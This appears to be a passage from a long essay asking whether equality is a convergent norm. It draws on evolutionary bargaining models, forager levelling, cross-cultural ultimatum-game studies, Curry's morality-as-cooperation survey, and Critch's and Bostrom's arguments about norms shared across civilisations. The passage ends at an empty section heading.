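The equilibrium in which blue gets 3 has disappeared. A blue player who demands 3 always gets 3, but would get at least 4 with either of the other demands. No blue therefore has a reason to demand 3, so reds have no reason to demand 7. The equal outcome remains an equilibrium, because a blue who raises its demand to 7 gets 4 instead of 5. The outcome in which blue gets 7 also remains an equilibrium, because a red who demands more than 3 gets nothing.

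Power also affects which of the two surviving outcomes the groups reach. Suppose a third of each group starts with each demand, and demands spread by replicator dynamics. If neither side has anything to fall back on, both groups end up demanding 5. If blues have 4 to fall back on, then after four generations about 54% of blues demand 7 and 52% of reds demand 3, and the groups go on to the unequal outcome. If blues have only 2 to fall back on, both groups still end up demanding 5.

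O'Connor describes simulations she ran with Justin Bruner in which the group with the higher disagreement point, the payoff it gets if bargaining fails, more often ends up demanding the larger share. This tendency grows with the difference in power. Powerful players lose less when bargaining fails, so they are slower to learn to make modest demands. The powerful group can still end up with the smaller share by chance, as long as that share is worth more than its disagreement point.

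A whole group can gain a bargaining advantage when only some of its members are powerful. If reds can see only a partner's colour, 3 becomes their best demand once more than two-fifths of blues demand 7, even if all the other blues would settle for 5. Those other blues then find they can get 7 too. O'Connor gives the example of a few men who use violence to get their way at home. Women who deal with them may become cautious around men in general, which can give the same advantage to men who have never threatened anyone.

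Advantage can also accumulate. In another of O'Connor's models, a group that does well in earlier bargains has a higher disagreement point (the payoff it gets if no deal is reached) in later ones. One group always ended up persistently ahead, very likely the one that started with more power.

### Small groups and overlapping categories

A smaller group can be at a disadvantage even when both groups have equal power. If reds are 10% of the population and people meet at random, a red meets blues in 90% of encounters, while a blue meets reds in 10%. Each red therefore deals with the other group nine times as often as each blue does, and reds adapt faster.

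Whether adapting faster helps a group depends on which demand does best at the start. Suppose that at first 35% of each group demand 3 from the other group, 20% demand 5 and 45% demand 7. These demands earn 3, 2.75 and 2.45 on average, so both groups learn to ask for less. The minority adapts faster and learns this first. Once more than five-sevenths of the minority demand 3, the majority does best by demanding 7, and equal terms are probably out of reach. But if 50% of each group start out demanding 3, 10% demanding 5 and 40% demanding 7, a demand of 7 does best. The minority then learns to demand 7 first, and the majority settles for 3.

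O'Connor expects the effect to hurt minorities more often than it helps them, because disadvantaged groups are usually less able to take risks and so move quickly to safe, low demands. She cites an experiment with human participants in which smaller groups tended to lose out. In some models, better information gives a group a similar advantage. If its members remember or hear about more past bargains, the group changes its demands less readily, and the other group adapts to it.

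People usually belong to several categories at once. Suppose blues get 7 out of 10 from reds, northerners get 7 out of 10 from southerners, and all four combinations are equally common. A red northerner and a blue southerner split evenly, as do two people of the same type. A blue northerner then averages 6.5, the two mixed types average 5, and a red southerner averages 3.5, getting 3 from three-quarters of partners. In this example, the two disadvantages add together. In simulations that combined minority status with lack of power, O'Connor and colleagues found that people at the intersection did significantly worse, which fits earlier theorists' view that such positions can carry a disadvantage of their own.

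In a lecture, O'Connor (2025) said that cultural evolution is more likely to produce inequity than equity once social categories exist. That seems plausible for groups that differ in power, size or information, as nearly all real groups do. For groups that differ only in a tag, the replication by Poza and colleagues suggests that equity is more likely, at least when agents use all of their memory.

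### Why repeated dealings do not single out equality

Repeated interaction gives even selfish agents a reason to cooperate, because agents who will meet again can punish one another for cheating. Defenders of convergence often appeal to this reasoning, but it also supports much less attractive arrangements.

The general result is called the folk theorem because game theorists knew it before anyone published it. Roughly, if players care enough about the future, almost any pattern of play can be an equilibrium, as long as each player gets more from it than the least the others could limit them to. Players keep to the pattern because they expect to be punished if they depart from it.

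In the same prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation gives each player 2, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. Suppose A and B repeat a three-round cycle in which both cooperate twice, then A defects while B cooperates. A averages 2.33 per round and B averages 1.33. If either departs from the cycle, both defect from then on and get 1 per round. B is being exploited, but 1.33 is better than 1, so B keeps to the cycle if it cares enough about future rounds.

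In this case, the chance of another round must be at least about 0.83. Equal cooperation needs a chance of only 0.5, so it can survive in shorter relationships. But in a long relationship both arrangements are equilibria, along with many others, and the theorem does not determine which one the players will reach.

B can end up with even less if A can do more harm. If A could hold B to 0.2 per round instead of 1, B would have reason to accept much less than 1.33. Some of the worst arrangements in history rested on such threats. Mills's racial contract is an agreement among white people that excludes everyone else, and O'Connor acknowledges that models of free bargaining between groups don't cover conquest and enslavement.

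Unequal treatment can also persist when people decide whether to help others partly by their reputation. *Learning Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games with Indirect Reciprocity* (2024) examines all 65,536 combinations of social norms and strategies in a model of this kind with a majority and a minority. Some stable combinations are cooperative and fair, but in others, members of the majority help only one another and the minority never helps anyone.

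Equality therefore supports cooperation, but so do many rival norms. To single out equality, one has to show that it is easier to reach or harder to dislodge than they are.

### How unequal norms break down

A disadvantaged group can organise. A single red who holds out for 5 only loses by it, but once more than two-sevenths of reds hold out (286 in a group of 1,000), blues do better to lower their demand from 7 to 5. Until then, the reds who hold out need some way of supporting one another, because each gets nothing from any blue who still demands 7. A red gets more by holding out than by accepting the smaller share only when more than three-fifths of blues demand 5.

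Persuading the blues one at a time is harder, because more than three-fifths of them would have to give up 2 units per bargain before an individual red gained by asking for 5. O'Connor concludes that moral education and anti-bias training may do little by themselves, and that places where marginalised people can communicate and coordinate may do more. She also argues for material changes such as redistribution, which matter in the game because blues with 4 to fall back on keep demanding 7 until more than two-thirds of reds hold out for 5. In a group of 1,000, that means 667 people instead of 286.

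Unequal norms might also break down through random choices, as in Young's model of a single population. If neither side has anything to fall back on, an unequal norm gives way when a little over two-sevenths of the reds that blues remember happened to demand 5. Equality is harder to upset, because reds start to back down only when over two-fifths of the blues they remember demanded 7, so equality has the advantage in the long run. Axtell and colleagues report that, with long enough memories, a large enough population and rare enough mistakes, society spends nearly all its time at equal division both within and between groups.

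But the wait may be too long to matter. With a memory of 20, a blue agent would need about six chance demands of 5 in its memory, but if agents choose at random 20% of the time, it would have only one or two on average. Axtell and colleagues did not measure how long class norms last, because escapes were too rare to study even with 10 agents of each type and a memory of 10. Weisbuch found that equality prevailed under a wider range of conditions in longer runs. But his standard runs had about 180,000 games per agent, while a person who played once a day for 80 years would play 29,200.

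Power can also reverse equality's long-run advantage. If blues have 4 to fall back on, they abandon equality once more than a third of the reds they remember demanded 3. Returning to equality takes more mistakes than leaving it, so over a very long time the society would spend most of its time with blues getting 7 and reds getting 3, which is also the split that Nash's bargaining solution gives.

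Finally, weakening the categories can undermine unequal norms, which depend on members of the disadvantaged group being unable to leave it. O'Connor describes models in which people can change their tags, and those who get less join the group that gets more until the tags are meaningless. Making membership harder to recognise has a similar effect. Suppose blues and reds are equally numerous and each player misreads its partner's colour with some fixed probability. A blue who demands 7 from an apparent red then sometimes faces another blue, or a red who has mistaken it for a red. If neither side has a fallback, the norm of 7 and 3 stops being an equilibrium once players misread more than one partner in six. If blues have a fallback of 4, the norm remains an equilibrium until players misread about 37% of their partners.

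People who benefit from a category have a reason to keep its boundaries clear. In the models O'Connor reviews, powerful groups learn to adopt distinguishing tags and to pay attention to markers that are unambiguous and hard to change. Weisbuch mentions medieval societies that forced Jews and lepers to wear particular clothes, which made their group membership very hard to mistake.

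## How often have human societies arrived at egalitarian norms?

To learn how often people have come to live by egalitarian norms, we need anthropologists' accounts of small societies and whatever archaeologists can infer about earlier ones, because models can show only that a norm would last under certain assumptions. The best-documented case is levelling among foragers, and the anthropologist Christopher Boehm has argued that nearly all humans once lived this way.

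### How foragers keep leaders weak

Anthropologists used to explain forager equality mostly by circumstances that produce it whether or not anyone wants it. For example, people who move camp every few weeks can't accumulate more than they can carry, and a leader gains little control over a group whose members keep changing. Boehm objected that no such explanation covers all the cases, since some egalitarian peoples are settled gardeners and others keep herds. They all have an ethos against bossiness and live in small local groups of a few dozen to a few hundred people. He therefore thought that the members themselves maintain equality.

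The sanctions usually start mild. Among the Mbuti, according to Thomson and colleagues, anyone may stand in the middle of the camp and harangue the others, and people find it mortifying to hear their own names. The !Kung, a San people, use their word for "chief" mockingly, and a successful hunter may stop hunting for a while so that other men can get the attention. If ridicule fails, people can ignore a domineering man's orders or move to another camp without him, and occasionally they drive him out.

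As a last resort, some societies kill a domineering man. Boehm reports that Aboriginal people in parts of Arnhem Land killed aggressive men who tried to dominate them, and that the Iliaura, another Australian group, handed one such man over to another group's vengeance party. The Yaruro of South America killed a "chief" who had made his own deals with outsiders. !Kung communities have executed extremely aggressive men. Boehm left out peoples such as the Gebusi of New Guinea, who killed supposed sorcerers, because the killers may not have been consciously singling out aggressive people.

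A band can fairly easily kill a leader who has no bodyguards or police. Hadza men own bows and poisoned arrows and can kill by stealth, so even a weak man is dangerous to a strong one.

In *Hierarchy in the Forest*, Boehm (1999) uses these cases to build a history of human politics. He argues that humans, like the other African apes, tend to form dominance hierarchies but also resent being dominated, so subordinates combine against the strongest. Boehm thinks that humans lived this way for thousands of generations, until about 12,000 years ago, and that chiefdoms with hereditary leaders became more common from about 5,000 years ago. The equality he describes holds mostly among adult men.

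Cases from several continents leave little doubt that levelling happens and that people often do it on purpose. But these cases don't tell us how often societies end up egalitarian, because Boehm was studying how egalitarian societies stay that way. A preliminary search of an ethnographic database by Thomson and colleagues suggests that this matters. They looked for passages on status and stratification in 73 hunter-gatherer cultures, and the first 400 paragraphs they coded contained little about egalitarianism and more often described some form of hierarchy. The search terms may partly explain this, since they would return descriptions of rank wherever rank existed. They narrowed their study to African foragers, who stood out as the most consistently egalitarian, only after this search.

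### Equality as a by-product

In Boehm's account, foragers disapprove of domination as a group. Stibbard-Hawkes and von Rueden put less weight on shared ideals and attribute the relative equality of these societies to six processes: risk-pooling, demand-sharing, building a reputation for generosity, status-levelling, deciding by consensus and moving between groups. In these processes, people mostly look after their own status, autonomy and access to resources.

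Selfish people can end up with equal shares when pooling risk benefits each of them. Suppose a hunter kills a large animal on one day in five, and the meat won't keep. Alone, he has no fresh meat on 80% of days. If five such hunters share every kill, they go without only when all five fail, which happens on about 33% of days.

Risk-pooling alone doesn't explain why the best hunter would share equally. If one of the five succeeds on 40% of days and the others on 10%, he brings in half the meat and takes home a fifth of it. Demand-sharing, in which people who have less ask for a share, often loudly, helps to explain why he accepts this. Someone with more meat than his family can eat before it rots loses little by giving in, while refusing would start an argument and give him a reputation for stinginess. People may also refuse a demand or hide what they have to avoid one, according to Laws,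 so demand-sharing equalises only what others can see.

In the Hadza experiment by Smith and colleagues, players could take from their partner as well as give, much as people do in demand-sharing. According to Baylor University's *Hunter-Gatherer ‘Egalitarianism’ Is More Complicated Than We Thought* (2026), only 40.9% of participants shared when they started with more than their partner, and 30% took even more. When they started with less, 58.8% took from their partner, often more than they needed to make the shares equal. Across both conditions, the most common choice was to take everything. The overall division was roughly equal only when players started with less, presumably because those who took everything offset those who took little or nothing.

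In *Are Humans Egalitarian?*, the economist Robin Hanson argues from the same six processes that humans have no general moral norm of egalitarianism. He says that people take part in the processes mainly for reasons other than equality, that each process reduces only a few kinds of inequality, and that societies differ greatly in which ones they have. The point about motives seems the weakest, because people can uphold a norm for selfish reasons, as when someone reports a burglar mainly to protect his own house. The point that each process is narrow is harder to answer. The Agta of the Philippines, for example, share food widely and move often, but parents commonly arrange their children's marriages. The Agta clearly have rules against some inequalities, but those rules alone don't show that they have a principle against inequality as such.

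In *Egalitarianism is not uniform*, a commentary on Stibbard-Hawkes and von Rueden's article, Meliou and Ramoglou accept that self-interest drives the six processes but object that some people are much better placed to use them. A woman with small children and few relatives elsewhere may be free to leave a camp but have no practical way to do so. Anyone may speak in a discussion that aims at consensus, but age, gender, family ties and recognised expertise affect whose opinion counts. If Meliou and Ramoglou are right, Stibbard-Hawkes and von Rueden's definition of an egalitarian society has a problem, because it concerns only what most individuals can secure, and a society could meet it while the same minority always went without.

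Researchers also disagree about how much moral conviction contributes. One test would be whether people confront a bully who has never troubled them. Thomson and colleagues report that among the San, stopping "big-shot" behaviour generally takes several people acting together. But they note that anyone who helps to stop a bully lowers the risk of becoming his next victim, so even people he has never troubled could be acting out of self-interest.

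### Was the Pleistocene egalitarian?

If Boehm is right, levelling was normal for most of human history, and hierarchy is a recent departure from it. Most of that history falls in the Pleistocene, the epoch of repeated ice ages that ended nearly 12,000 years ago. Nobody can observe a Pleistocene band, so researchers have mostly relied on recent foragers. *The Evolution of Equality* (2024) describes how some scholars compiled generalisations about the egalitarianism of modern hunter-gatherers and projected them onto our earliest ancestors.

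Singh and Glowacki (2022), in *Human social organization during the Late Pleistocene*, call this picture the nomadic-egalitarian model and propose replacing it with a "diverse histories" model. They argue that recent foragers are a doubtful guide to the past because many have lived on marginal land and dealt with farming neighbours. They find, using evidence from 34 regions of the world, that peoples without agriculture were often more settled and more stratified than the nomadic-egalitarian model suggests. The peoples of the Northwest Coast of North America, for example, lived largely on fish and did not farm, but they had nobles and kept slaves. Singh and Glowacki infer from finds at 27 African sites of the Middle Stone Age that societies were probably this varied throughout the Late Pleistocene, which began about 130,000 years ago.

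Archaeologists have found elaborate burials from between 40,000 and 10,000 years ago, and often interpret them as signs of rank. In *Farewell to the ‘childhood of man’*, the archaeologist David Wengrow and the anthropologist David Graeber suggest that Ice Age hunter-gatherers deliberately alternated between hierarchical and egalitarian arrangements because their environments changed so much with the seasons.

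Archaeological finds probably exaggerate how common hierarchy was in the Pleistocene, because rich graves survive while a band that kept its members equal by mocking boasters would leave hardly any trace. For the same reason, there is hardly any direct evidence of egalitarian bands. Boehm acknowledges that anyone who writes about politics in this period has to triangulate, and he does so by reasoning from living foragers and apes.

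The more varied picture may better support the claim that equality is a convergent norm. If all humans had lived in egalitarian bands since our species began, they might have inherited the arrangement from a single ancestral population, and it would count as one discovery. If societies kept moving between hierarchy and equality, people must have arrived at equality many times. But they would also have arrived at hierarchy many times, so anyone who makes the claim has to specify the conditions that lead to equality.

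### Storage, defensible wealth and numbers

The anthropologist James Woodburn distinguished immediate-return societies, where people soon eat what they hunt and gather, from delayed-return societies, where they put work into something that benefits them later, such as a beehive or a herd. Someone who builds hives needs to know that others won't empty them. Delayed returns therefore encourage property rights, and children can inherit property.

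The four African groups in Thomson and colleagues' study allow a rough comparison. The Mbuti, Hadza and San traditionally had fairly immediate returns. The Okiek of Kenya and Tanzania traded honey, their lineages controlled the rights to it, and sons inherited hives and livestock. The figures below are the percentages of relevant ethnographic paragraphs that mention each practice.

| Group | Moving between places and groups | Open access to resources and roles | Sharing and transfers | Enforcing social norms | Number of paragraphs |
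|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mbuti | 24% | 29% | 24% | 72% | 160 |
| Hadza | 48% | 21% | 30% | 48% | 33 |
| San | 30% | 41% | 36% | 45% | 307 |
| Okiek | 5% | 26% | 19% | 30% | 43 |

These percentages measure what ethnographers chose to write about, and the Hadza and Okiek figures each come from only a few dozen paragraphs. Still, the difference in mobility is large, and there is a good reason to expect it to matter.

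A bully can take less from people who are able to leave. Suppose that moving to another camp takes a family 2 units of effort. If a bully demands 3 units, the family does better to leave. But if leaving also means abandoning stored honey or grain worth 50 units, the family does better to meet any demand below 52, unless others will help it resist. So storage gives the strong something worth taking and makes it harder for everyone else to leave.

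Wealth must also be defensible before anyone can monopolise it. A family can guard a herd or a good fishing place, but nobody can guard game scattered across a plain. The Datoga, who herd cattle, share territory with the Hadza and often trade and intermarry with them. Among the Datoga, first-born sons of household heads inherit leadership positions, some men have many more wives than others, and richer households are better nourished than poorer ones. Many Datoga move often, but they have fewer opportunities than the Hadza to join a different group. This suggests that being able to leave one another protects people, and that moving together does little.

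The Tsimane of Bolivia grow crops and are fairly settled, but they still decide by consensus and penalise anyone who is stingy or self-important. Their farming is not intensive, and people generally have rights to use land without owning it outright. Societies with this kind of economy tend to have about as much wealth inequality as mobile foragers, and much less than intensive farmers. Inequality therefore seems to depend more on whether wealth can be inherited and defended than on whether people farm or settle down.

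Group size matters too, since ridicule works best among people who know one another. After the Lanoh of Malaysia resettled in larger communities in the late twentieth century, they competed more for leadership. Elders began to assert more influence over younger men and women, and justified this as necessary for cohesion and security. But the Lanoh's way of life also changed. Way of life and community size often change together, which makes it hard to separate their effects.

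Boehm regards modern democracy as levelling on a larger scale, with citizens using their votes to keep leaders in check. If he is right, levelling is possible in large societies, but it requires institutions that a camp of thirty people doesn't need.

### Ultimatum games in fifteen societies

Levelling restrains the strong, but it doesn't determine how two people will divide a windfall. *In Search of Homo Economicus* (Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, 2001) reported results from the ultimatum game in 15 small-scale societies, including foragers, herders and farmers. Players did not know who their partners were.

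Henrich and colleagues found no society in which people played as pure self-interest predicts, but they didn't find a shared standard of fairness either. Average offers ranged from 26% of the total among the Machiguenga of the Peruvian Amazon to 58% among the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia. In industrial societies, average offers are typically close to 44%.

Responders also varied. The Machiguenga accepted nearly every offer, however low, while the Au and Gnau of New Guinea sometimes rejected offers of more than half. Henrich and colleagues relate these rejections to a local custom in which accepting a large gift puts the recipient under an obligation to the giver.

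Offers varied with how far a society relied on markets and how much its members gained by cooperating with people outside their own family. Machiguenga families mostly fend for themselves, whereas the Lamalera need large crews to catch a whale and have detailed rules for dividing it. Together, the two features accounted for about two-thirds of the variation between groups in the 2001 analysis, and for about half in a fuller analysis the team published in 2005. Individual characteristics such as age, sex and wealth explained little. The exact percentages don't deserve much weight, because there were so few societies and the researchers themselves ranked them on both features. But the pattern is consistent with the models in which equal division has an advantage when people gain by cooperating.

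By contrast, societies known for egalitarianism did not always make high offers. Hadza proposers in small camps offered 27% on average, and responders rejected more than a quarter of the offers. The low offers make sense if the Hadza share mostly because people demand it, since no neighbour is present to demand a share in an anonymous game.

Markets may strengthen some egalitarian norms and weaken others. Societies that relied more on markets made more equal offers, but Baylor University reports that Hadza with more exposure to markets and farming were slightly more accepting of unequal outcomes. People may learn from trade to offer strangers acceptable terms, but trade may also weaken the expectation that they will share what they already have. Stibbard-Hawkes has found that the Hadza expect people to share hunted meat, but have very different ideas about cash and grain. If this explanation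 is right, the growth of markets could make individual bargains more equal while making overall wealth less equal.

### Fair division among seven moral rules

In *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (2019), Oliver Scott Curry, Daniel Mullins and Harvey Whitehouse tested "morality as cooperation", the theory that moral rules are solutions to recurring problems of cooperation. They used game theory to distinguish these problems, and from them predicted that people everywhere would regard seven kinds of behaviour as good: helping relatives, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed resources fairly, and respecting what others already possess.

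They then examined ethnographic records of 60 societies and found 962 cases where they could tell how people judged one of these behaviours. People judged it to be good in all but one. The exception was from Chuuk in Micronesia, where people could admire someone for stealing openly because it showed he wasn't afraid of others.

People approved of these behaviours in nearly every case where ethnographers recorded a judgement, but this does not show that every society had all seven rules. Most of the rules appeared in most of the societies, but fair division, the least common, appeared in only a minority. Its true frequency could be higher, because ethnographers may have paid less attention to how people divided things than to what they owed their relatives. People can also consider a division fair because it reflects effort or need, in which case it may not be equal. Curry and colleagues'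 results therefore support equal shares less strongly than the overall agreement might suggest.

Deference to superiors appeared more often than fair division. In the theory of morality as cooperation, deference is a way to avoid fights. If two people want the same thing and both know who would win, both avoid injury when the weaker one gives way. People who are evenly matched have a reason to divide the thing instead. The theory therefore predicts deference or fair division depending on the parties' relative strength, and an egalitarian cannot appeal to its account of fair division while ignoring its account of deference.

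### How many independent cases?

Galton's problem applies to the agreement among these 60 societies too. Curry and colleagues used a standard sample that researchers had designed to limit common history, but trade, conquest and missionaries have connected most of the world's peoples in some way. A formula from statistics shows how much this could matter. If every pair of n societies has a correlation of ρ, they provide as much information about the average as

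n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent societies. With a correlation of only 0.1, 60 societies are worth about 9 independent ones, and with a correlation of 0.5 they are worth about 2. Adding more societies hardly helps. At a correlation of 0.1, even a thousand would be worth fewer than 10. Nobody knows the true correlation for moral rules, and it is probably different for each rule.

Societies can also look alike because the same people described them. Thomson and colleagues' evidence on the Mbuti comes from only five documents, and the ethnographer Colin Turnbull wrote most of the passages they quote. On the other hand, the Hadza and the Datoga have remained very different despite trade and intermarriage. Political norms evidently don't always spread through contact, so similarities between distant peoples may not be due to copying.

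Even if every society had worked out its norms independently, all their members would have been human, and an adult human has to sleep and cannot fight off several companions. Boehm traces the habit of forming coalitions against bullies to an African ape that may have lived 5 to 7 million years ago. If he is right, levelling in Australia and in the Arctic comes from the same inherited tendency. Agreement among human societies is then good evidence about what humans do, but weak evidence about what agents would do if they were harder to overpower or did not mind being dominated.

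The differences between societies are more useful. Human biology is much the same everywhere, so it can't explain why the Hadza and the Datoga live so differently. Their circumstances must explain it, and we can describe those without referring to anything uniquely human. People tend to keep one another from dominating where they can easily leave, where nobody can hoard or fence off what others need, and where a few people acting together can defeat any individual. Equal offers in the ultimatum game are associated with different circumstances, namely markets and livelihoods that depend on working with people outside the family.

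Neither set of circumstances seems enough to produce equal standing. The Hadza live under the first, yet they exclude women from the best cuts of meat.

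## Would intelligent beings with a different origin agree on equality?

Nobody has observed a civilisation with a different origin, so any argument about what such beings would agree on has to start from things every civilisation must have, such as members who depend on one another and resources they could lose. Critch has worked out such an argument in detail.

### The answer everyone would try to give

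In *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal*, Critch starts with two people who have agreed to meet in Paris tomorrow but have not chosen a place or time. If phones are down across the city, and each person knows that the other knows it, they will probably both go to the Eiffel Tower at noon. If ten strangers join the same game, the Eiffel Tower becomes a safer guess, because a large group's favourite choice is easier to predict than one person's choice. More people are then willing to go there, which makes the guess even safer.

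Critch puts moral questions in the same form. Suppose each member of a population must answer separately whether some behaviour is "good" or "bad", and they all know that everyone is trying to give the most common answer. Critch calls the answer most of them would give the population's Schelling answer. The population he considers includes every plausible kind of intelligent civilisation. Its members share no landmarks or history, so they must rely on facts that any civilisation would know.

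The claim is weaker than it may sound. "Good" means only that a behaviour counts in favour of a plan, all else equal, so "stealing is bad" leaves room for stealing in an emergency. Beings who steal all the time could still recognise "bad" as the Schelling answer.

Critch's main example is stealing, which he defines without mentioning human property law. Stealing, roughly, means taking resources from an agent that can coordinate with others, without its permission and in a way that upsets expectations about who controls what. Anything that makes plans needs some of its resources to stay where it put them. Even a cell dies if its chemical processes interfere with one another too much. A norm against stealing therefore helps a civilisation survive and grow. A civilisation that openly praised stealing would have to guard everything against everyone. The exceptions one can imagine are contrived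 or change what "stealing" means.

There is a short argument for answering "bad" and none for the other answer. Very different beings could notice this, and each would expect the others to notice it too. "Bad" then becomes the safe guess, just as the Eiffel Tower is for two people who want to meet in Paris but can't agree on a place beforehand.

Critch also asks whether a norm stays useful at every scale of organisation. A rule against stealing helps people live together in a town, and also helps towns and civilisations deal with one another. Groups that follow such norms can combine into larger groups, whose members then make up more of the population. He uses the same reasoning to conclude that trade is good when it benefits both sides.

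Critch acknowledges that short arguments can mislead. Suppose 20% of the population thinks a behaviour is bad for a simple reason, 10% thinks it is good for another simple reason, and 70% thinks it is good for a reason too complex for humans to find. The Schelling answer may well be "good", but humans would probably guess "bad".

### The norms Critch derives

Critch lists seven further questions and gives what he believes are their Schelling answers.

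| Behaviour | Answer |
|---|---|
| AIs and humans treating each other with respect and kindness | Good |
| Irrevocably excluding a class of intelligent systems, such as humans or AIs, from possible cooperation | Bad |
| Being cautious at first about whom to cooperate with, which rewards visible trustworthiness | Good |
| One civilisation or culture destroying another | Bad |
| Building the capacity to coordinate across different value systems | Good |
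| Keeping resource boundaries stable, and bargaining instead of seizing | Good |
| Exploring together which moral norms are widely shared | Good |

He leaves out the detailed arguments, partly to see whether other humans and AIs can derive the same answers independently. (An AI trained on human writing would not be a very independent check.)

Equal shares are not on the list. The norm about resources favours bargaining from stable holdings, and bargaining gave A 7 of the 10 units when A could secure 4 alone. Critch's definition of stealing doesn't favour equality either. He says his argument does not depend on any particular system of property, only on stable expectations about who controls what. A hunter who hides a kill upsets those expectations in a camp where everyone expects a share of the meat, but so does a peasant who hides grain in a society where peasants expect to hand half the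 harvest to a lord.

The norms that call for mutual respect and forbid permanent exclusion come closer to requiring equal standing, but a council could treat every member politely and expel nobody while giving some members ten votes and others one. The list does not include levelling, although its norms against seizure and destruction prohibit much of what levellers resist.

### Putting equality to the same test

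The applications below extend Critch's test to the three kinds of equality, and the conclusions are not his own.

There is a short argument from symmetry that dividing a joint good equally is good. No argument that it is bad is as simple, so if the population had to choose between these two answers, it would probably choose "good".

Several unequal ways of dividing have defences as short as the one for equality. One is to divide by need. If two beings have 10 units of water, and one needs 7 to survive while the other needs 3, an equal division kills the first and a division by need saves both. Another is to divide by contribution. Suppose two partners split everything equally, and one could produce 6 more units but would find the work worthwhile only if it received more than 4 of them. It would receive 3, so it doesn't do the work, though it would if it could keep all 6. A third is to divide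 by role. On a leaking ship, the pump should get fuel before the cabin heaters, since everyone drowns if the pump stops.

None of these defences relies on anything unique to humans. *Morality as Cooperation Part I*, from a three-part essay on how moral rules aid cooperation, describes fair distribution as proportional to either need or effort, which leaves out equal division.

Equal shares, need, contribution and role could therefore all receive the answer "good", and a question with only two possible answers can't rank them. Critch's definition also allows questions with more answers, so the population could instead try to agree on one of the four rules. Equal shares might then have an advantage, because it requires only counting the claimants, while the other rules require measuring needs or contributions, or deciding which roles matter. This is an advantage among humans, but very different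 beings may not agree on what to count. Suppose a civilisation of nine billion individuals and a single mind that spans a planet find 100 units of metal. They get 50 units each if each civilisation counts once, but the planetary mind gets practically nothing if each individual counts once.

Equal shares also work badly at some scales. Critch compares civilisations to organisms, whose cells have to exchange resources to live. Cells receive resources according to their role or need, not in equal amounts. The human brain makes up about 2% of the body's weight but uses about a fifth of its energy at rest, and a body that fed all its tissues equally would die.

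No one can briefly defend dividing things unequally for no reason, so a very diverse population might agree to divide them equally unless someone can point to a relevant difference. But this agreement would only commit them to treating like cases alike, which is weaker than requiring equal shares.

The short argument for equal standing is that a being which discounts the interests of the weak invites anyone stronger to discount its own. Critch made a version of this argument after a commenter proposed that exploiting powerless sentient beings would turn out to be "good". He said that sentient beings would generally want something like insurance in case they became powerless themselves, though he was less confident of this than of his answer on stealing.

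Insurance supports a minimum level of protection more than it supports equality. A being could want a guarantee against unlimited exploitation without wanting everyone's interests to count the same. Critch himself thinks boundary norms protect grass less strongly than they protect humans, although he gives grass a value slightly above zero. If moral standing comes in degrees between grass and humans, a far more capable mind could rank humans below itself. To prevent this, the population would need a short argument for a threshold above which everyone counts equally. Rawls's sense of justice is one possible threshold, but other kinds of beings might not choose it.

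Of the egalitarian norms, levelling is the most likely to be shared by intelligent beings with a different origin, at least where it is aimed at coercion. If stealing is bad, then an agent strong enough to take whatever it likes threatens everyone else, and they have a reason to combine against it. This reasoning applies to people, to states and perhaps to civilisations. A commenter, writing with help from an AI, proposed a related norm against letting one part of a civilisation control how the whole evaluates claims to knowledge, because such control would make the civilisation fragile.

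However, letting one member give orders also has a short defence, which is that groups sometimes need quick decisions. The population might therefore agree about members who seize things but disagree about those who only give orders. Some methods of levelling, such as killing a bully, would also need their own defence.

### Norms among civilisations that never meet

Critch had earlier considered civilisations too far apart to exchange signals. Some people imagine that two such civilisations could trade by simulating each other. One that cares about animals and one that cares about paperclips could each do a little of what the other wants, provided each could predict that the other would do its part.

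Critch thought this story contained two mistakes. Simulating a civilisation takes much more computation than reasoning about what it would conclude, and a civilisation gains more by working out what civilisations in general would accept than by making a deal with a single imagined partner. He regarded much of human moral philosophy as a rough attempt to work this out.

The norms Critch expected to emerge mostly concern boundaries, such as a cell membrane, a person's skin, a garden fence, a firewall or a national border. Respecting a boundary means crossing it only with consent. These norms give everyone the same protection, but they protect whatever each party already has, so a civilisation with a thousand stars and one with a single planet would both keep what they hold. Critch also did not expect AI systems to discover and obey such norms automatically.

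When a reader asked why civilisations would not merge their goals into one, Critch replied that they would first have to agree on a method. They could maximise the product of their gains, as Nash's rule does, or the sum of their utilities, as Harsanyi's does, and they would need some protection against members who exaggerated their preferences. The two rules can give very different shares, so civilisations could agree completely about respecting boundaries and still disagree about which rule to use.

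In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2024) writes that there is probably a "cosmic host", meaning one or more beings whose preferences and agreements dominate the cosmos. The host might consist of advanced civilisations elsewhere in the universe, beings who are simulating ours, a god, or superintelligent systems that humans have yet to build. Its members might share norms because advanced societies develop in similar directions, because they deal with one another directly, or because each predicts what the others will do.

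Bostrom argues that humans would have both prudential and moral reasons to respect these norms. He compares the moral reason to one you might have in a sleeping compartment on a train. If you share the compartment with several people who want the window open, you may have reason to leave it open even if you are strong enough to close it.

He does not claim that members of the host would have equal influence over its norms. He mentions several possible weightings, including one vote for each person, country or civilisation, one vote per joule of free energy or per computer operation, and more votes for civilisations that are older or more powerful. The choice can change the result a great deal. If one civilisation has nine billion people and 10 units of energy, and another has one billion people and 90 units, the first gets 90% of the votes when they are allocated by population but only 10%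 when they are allocated by energy.

| Weighting | First civilisation | Second civilisation |
|---|---|---|
| One person, one vote | 90% | 10% |
| One civilisation, one vote | 50% | 50% |
| One unit of energy, one vote | 10% | 90% |

Each row describes a way of treating something equally. If each civilisation has one vote, each person in the smaller one has nine times the influence of a person in the larger one, so equality between civilisations produces inequality between people. A rule against stealing does not have this problem. Counting people is also difficult if some of them are software, because a civilisation of software could double its votes by copying all its members.

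Bostrom warns against choosing the weighting that seems fairest to us and insisting on it regardless of what the others have agreed. He adds that cosmic norms might reflect preferences weighted by resources or power. Every member could then know and follow the norms even though some members' preferences counted far more than others'.

Such norms may also not exist. For Bostrom's argument to give humans any guidance, other advanced civilisations must exist, and they must reason in ways that others can predict. They must be able to coordinate, even where a message takes thousands of years to arrive, and must have lasting preferences about distant places. Some of those preferences must give outsiders a reason to comply, and outsiders must be able to discover them. Nobody has established any of these six conditions. Even if each had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance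 that all six are true would be only about 26%, and expecting the norms to be egalitarian adds a seventh condition.

### A derivation for any rational agent

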